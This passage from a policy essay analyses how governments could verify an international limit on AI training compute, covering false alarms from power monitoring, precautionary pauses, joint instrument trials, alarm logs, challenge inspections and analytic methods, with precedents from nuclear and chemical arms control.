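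At a declared site, a better option is to switch the chips off. Under the draft, if monitors can't be confident that chips are complying, the operator must power them down, and inspectors check that they stay off. Inspectors can do this with the same power meter that triggered the alarm. A two-week pause at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. That is expensive for the operator but far less harmful than a war, and a guilty operator's training run makes no progress during the pause.

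Some of these pauses would be unnecessary responses to false alarms. If chance alone produced one false alarm a day across the 1,000 declared sites and each led to a two-week pause, about 14 sites (1.4%) would be idle at any time. Governments might accept that, but probably not a rival using pauses to harass their leading companies.

A pause can't help with a site that nobody has found, and a government may refuse to order one. A refusal is evidence of guilt, since an innocent operator would lose only money by agreeing, but it isn't proof. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for protective actions. Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors, and it seemed to be concealing a larger violation. But the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It thought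 Saddam Hussein had kept up the doubt partly to deter Iran.

### How much doubt a government accepts

R depends on how a government values its security, its companies and its relations with a rival, so no instrument can measure it, and officials in the same government may disagree about it. Daley takes this point from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Scientists can estimate how small an explosion their seismographs would detect and how often they would mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but they can't decide how much of the remaining risk a country should accept.

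The 1963 argument over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was of this kind. Suppose that a country had 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Seven is clearly better, but the calculation doesn't show that 31% is enough or that 14% is too little.

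Supporters and opponents of the test ban could both make honest technical arguments, but each side chose assumptions that suited its conclusion. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed that this would be fairly easy and treated any chance of success as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters pointed out that the state would have to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide every other trace, and would face serious consequences if caught.

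Daley expects the same argument over a limit on training compute. An opponent could describe a training run spread over dozens of small sites, each in a building that looks like a supermarket, and demand that monitors be able to detect it. A supporter could reply that the state would need thousands of chips, fast connections between sites and a staff that kept the secret. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed still need years of research, so opponents of an early agreement could point to many real gaps.

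The two parties may also want different thresholds. A state that is ahead and expects to stay ahead loses less from a missed violation than one that fears falling permanently behind. If Washington had an R of 2 and Beijing an R of 10, Washington would accuse when the chance of a violation reached 33%, and Beijing when it reached 9%. Even if both agreed that an alarm had a 15% chance of being true, Beijing would want to accuse and Washington would think it reckless.

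## Procedures meant to reduce the errors

Washington and Beijing could agree on how likely an alarm is to indicate a real violation, even if they never agree on how much doubt to accept. That would require measured error rates, a record of past alarms, a private way to ask questions and analysts who handle probabilities well. Governments have tried versions of all these in older agreements or in intelligence work, with mixed results.

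### Testing the instruments together

The best results for detecting training with a facility's power meter come from simulations, so nobody knows how often analysts reading such a meter would mistake real serving for training. Two governments could test this before signing an agreement by installing these meters at data centres, having some operators train a small model while others serve customers, and asking analysts who don't know which is which to judge the readings.

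As a rule of thumb, if n tests at compliant sites produce no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a site raises a false alarm on at most 0.1% of days, the trial needs about 3,000 days of readings without one, such as 100 sites for a month. By the same rule, the meter must catch about 30 staged violations in a row to show that it catches at least 90% of violations. Staging them is cheap, because an hour of training on 10,000 H100s costs $20,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It also uses only about 10^22 FLOP, far below the cap in the example agreement.

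The choice of sites for a trial matters more than the number of days it runs. If 2% of data centres run overnight batch jobs that look like training, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A sample without them would miss the main source of repeated false alarms, so the trial's designers should deliberately include sites likely to cause them.

Such trials can correct measurement errors, as a nuclear case shows. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union was probably testing weapons above the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high, because shock waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than under Nevada, where the Americans had calibrated their formula. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured an explosion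 at the other's site, so that seismologists could compare distant readings with a yield measured at the site. The treaty entered into force in 1990. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the experiment as a case of adversaries developing verification together while competing in weapons.

The Group of Scientific Experts began work in Geneva in 1976, testing methods for monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests before one existed. It held international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. Daley cites the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, because the 1996 treaty adopted ideas the group had developed. But the work took two decades, even with arms control institutions already in place. For AI, he wants short, revisable test cycles that measure what each monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly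 it gives warning. These might start with separate national or unofficial exercises.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes trial audits and inspections of data centres, and notes that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree its model for inspections. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. If training became six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost 8,000-fold over those five years, so the trials would have to cover ever smaller training runs.

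Even a good trial measures detection only for the violations its designers thought to stage, and a state that has seen the results can use them to hide violations better. Daley suggests agreeing on the evasion methods in advance, having independent teams repeat the tests, and publishing conclusions and uncertainty ranges while keeping sensitive methods secret. These steps make the published detection rate more trustworthy, but it still won't apply to evasion methods that nobody anticipated.

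### Recording what is normal

An alarm is more informative when the analyst knows what a site usually does. If a data centre has run batch jobs every night for a year, another alarm at 2 a.m. gives her almost no new information, but one at noon is worth asking about.

The IAEA requires nuclear facilities to list the quantity, form and location of all their nuclear material, and compares the lists with what inspectors find. Krawec proposes a confidential hardware inventory as the equivalent for data centres, but considers it hard to achieve because no authority could demand one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create that authority. States would submit a register of their chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would show which chips a site had but not what they did, so monitors would also need a continuous record of each site's power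 use.

A baseline can hide violations. If a site is already violating the agreement when monitors start recording, they will treat the violation as normal. An operator could also run innocent batch jobs for months and then replace one with a training run.

Syria shows how incomplete a state's own declarations can be. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, Syria declared 26 sites related to chemical weapons, but information given to inspectors suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved. After visits in 2025, the inspectors thought that Syria might have been required to declare at least two locations. They can find out whether the other suspicions are true only by visiting the sites.

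Monitors should also log every alarm, with the readings, the explanation and how they confirmed it. Such a log supplies much of the missing information about the base rate. If investigators have traced 200 alarms to innocent causes and none to a violation, the chance that the next one is a violation is 1 in 202 by Laplace's rule, or about 0.5%. The analyst can use this probability directly, without guessing how many sites are cheating. But the investigators must be able to recognise a violation, and they must keep any alarm they can't explain in the log as unexplained.

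The log doesn't record violations that set off no alarm. To estimate how many there are, inspectors have to visit a random sample of the sites that have never raised one. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 declared sites have never raised an alarm, and that thorough inspections of 50 of them find nothing wrong. At the same 95% confidence, the 950 could still include up to about 55 violators. Inspectors would have to visit about 250 sites to rule out more than ten.

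Public information can help explain alarms. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers and social media posts, updates twice a day and ranks items by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each one. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. An analyst might learn from it that a company launched a popular model the same week its power use jumped.

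### Asking before accusing

Raising a suspected violation privately can prevent a false accusation. In 1973 American intelligence noticed extra silos at Soviet missile fields. Silos meant for missiles would have broken the arms agreement signed the year before. The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential joint body, and the Soviets replied that the silos were launch-control posts. The United States accepted this explanation in early 1977, after further talks and more intelligence, in a process that took almost four years.

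Baker and colleagues list a request for clarification as the first response to ambiguous evidence. The next is a focused investigation, in which monitors might check more chips or interview more staff at the suspicious site than would be practical at every site. If the evidence is still ambiguous, the parties could authorise more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, and in extreme cases a precautionary pause. An operator that wants to avoid a focused investigation has a reason to keep good records.

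The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states similar options. A state can ask the treaty's Executive Council to clarify a suspicion, and if doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members, to do so (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

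No state had used this right when Tucker wrote, five years after the treaty took effect, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. In June 2026 Scher described the right as still unused. According to Tucker, the decision to request an inspection depends partly on political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return.

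The likely result of an inspection may also deter accusers from requesting one. Tucker thinks inspectors are more likely to find a pattern of anomalies than filled munitions. Suppose an inspection finds signs of a violation at 40% of guilty sites and 2% of innocent ones. An accuser who was 50% sure of a violation beforehand should still be 38% sure after a clean result, but the accused would present that result as an acquittal.

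States have pursued their suspicions by other means. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, partly because the choice of one target was questionable. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia in November 2026 of using riot-control agents in battle, relying on a Ukrainian national report. It also asked for international investigators to identify those responsible.

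A right to request inspections may deter cheating even if nobody has used it, but nobody knows how often such inspections would reach the wrong conclusion. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile. By contrast, New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and both sides used them routinely for years, so choosing a base to inspect did not imply an accusation.

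An AI agreement could use the same approach. If some of the 20 challenge inspections a year in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues required neither evidence nor the Council's consent, a government could use them to inspect flagged sites without revealing its suspicions.

The visits could also cause errors. In British trial inspections that Tucker describes, inspectors became suspicious when the hosts seemed too helpful. The British also concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. However, none of these procedures can find a site that nobody suspects, because inspectors need to know where to go.

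### Whether structured techniques help

Many intelligence agencies recommend weighing evidence through the analysis of competing hypotheses, which favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that confirms their view.

Controlled tests have been disappointing. In the tribe experiment by Dhami, Belton and Mandel, the trained analysts used base rates less often and skipped some of the technique's steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. For *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 people to judge the probability of two explanations in six cases with evidence of varying reliability. Those who used the technique were no more consistent than those who used none. Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested a version taught to British analysts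 and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) did find a reduction, but only among people without professional experience of analysis.

One likely reason is that counting contradictions ignores how strong each one is. Suppose an analyst is deciding whether a site is being used for training or batch serving. Three clues are each 1.2 times as likely if the site is training. A fourth, the operator's job records, is 20 times as likely if it is batch serving. Counting gives three contradictions against batch serving and one against training, which favours training. Multiplying the likelihood ratios favours batch serving by about 12 to 1.

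Simpler methods have done better. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami took the judgments from the tribe experiment, adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61%. In Mandel's study of Canadian trainees, brief instruction in organising the information made their probabilities more consistent with Bayes' rule, though he tested them immediately afterwards and had no untrained comparison group. With either method, someone still has to think of batch serving, and averaging can't remove a mistake that every analyst makes.

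### Numbers and scores

Analysts often express probabilities in words, and readers interpret the same words very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Its main author, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Current American guidelines define "remote" as 1% to 5%, which is still too broad for judging alarms. If the test in the earlier example flags a site, the probability of a violation rises from 1% to 15%, or from 5% to 49%.

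When analysts state probabilities as numbers, agencies can also check how accurate they are. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts with what happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions, and a statistical adjustment corrected much of it.

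Training can also improve forecasting. From 2011 the American research agency IARPA ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast political events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years. The organisers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

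Success on such questions may not carry over to rare violations. If ten of 1,000 sites are in violation, an analyst who puts the chance of a violation at 1% for every site gets an average Brier score of 0.0099, almost the same as the 0.0100 for an analyst who says violations are impossible. The tournament's questions also had public answers within months, whereas nobody may ever learn that a site cleared as compliant was in violation. Scoring that site as compliant rewards the analyst for missing the violation.

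People can also become less attentive when what they are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Joint trials could give analysts practice with known answers. But if half of the practice sites are in violation, the analysts may learn to expect far more violations than they will meet, or stop noticing the real ones later.

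### Who should judge the evidence

Two governments could each follow all of this advice and still suspect the other's analysts of bias. A joint or neutral technical panel might be more credible. Daley suggests a panel whose members either have security clearances or are trusted by both sides.

In 2020, chemical weapons investigators concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time that the treaty's technical secretariat had formally charged a member with using such weapons. Readers have to guess whether "reasonable grounds to believe" means 60% or 95% confidence, so a panel judging compliance with an AI agreement should report its confidence as a number.

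Scher and colleagues would give the technical work to a Coalition Technical Body, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions, and the Executive Council would decide whether a violation had occurred. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser and the accused take no part when that treaty's own Executive Council considers whether to stop a challenge inspection. If a two-member council followed the same rule, it could not decide a case in which one member accused the other.

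The technical body would have no spies or satellites of its own, so it would depend on intelligence from governments. But the draft requires it to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Read literally, this requirement would send American evidence about a hidden Chinese site to Beijing, which could then identify the source. Washington would probably withhold its best evidence as a result, and the panel would have to judge without it.

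Harack and colleagues propose a partial solution. Software in a data centre that both sides have checked could compare confidential records and reveal only the result. This would work better for training logs than for spies' reports, because software can't tell whether an informant is lying.

A panel's accuracy also depends on who its members are. If nine members were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 98% of the time. If three of the nine were Americans who always voted against China and three were Chinese members who always voted for it, the other three would decide, and the majority would be right only 90% of the time. If all nine relied on the same misleading file, the panel would be no more reliable than one member.

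### Whether there is time for procedure

Trials, baselines, alarm logs and training use up no warning time, because governments do this work before an alarm. They may also save time, since an analyst who already knows a site's batch jobs can dismiss a false alarm in an hour. Questions, inspectors and a panel take longer, and a government facing a short breakout may object that it can't wait for them.

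Consultation and inspection take time, but preparation can shorten them. The International Peace Institute (2017) reports that investigators of alleged chemical attacks can deploy in under 24 hours. Practical obstacles can cause more delay than the rules do. In a fictional exercise that Tucker describes, 30 inspectors had to reach a country on two airlines that could each carry only ten of them a day.

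Suppose an AI agreement allowed five days for an explanation and one day for access, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, plus 12 hours for a vote and 84 hours for an inspection, as in the chemical treaty. These steps would take ten days in total. With ten more days for detection and seven for the final decision, a government would have two days left before a 29-day run finished. In the earlier example, which allowed 14 days for assessment, the government was two days too late. For a 290-day run, even a two-month review would leave 213 days.

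A five-day run would leave no time for this sequence, so the parties would have to agree in advance on an automatic pause or accept that their procedures could only establish afterward what had happened. For runs of a few weeks, faster detection is a better way to save time than skipping the consultation. Baker and colleagues estimate that monitors who collect and check declarations more often can usually detect violations twice as quickly for about twice the cost. Cutting detection from ten days to five would save as much time as dropping the five-day consultation, and no one would have to make an accusation on weaker evidence.
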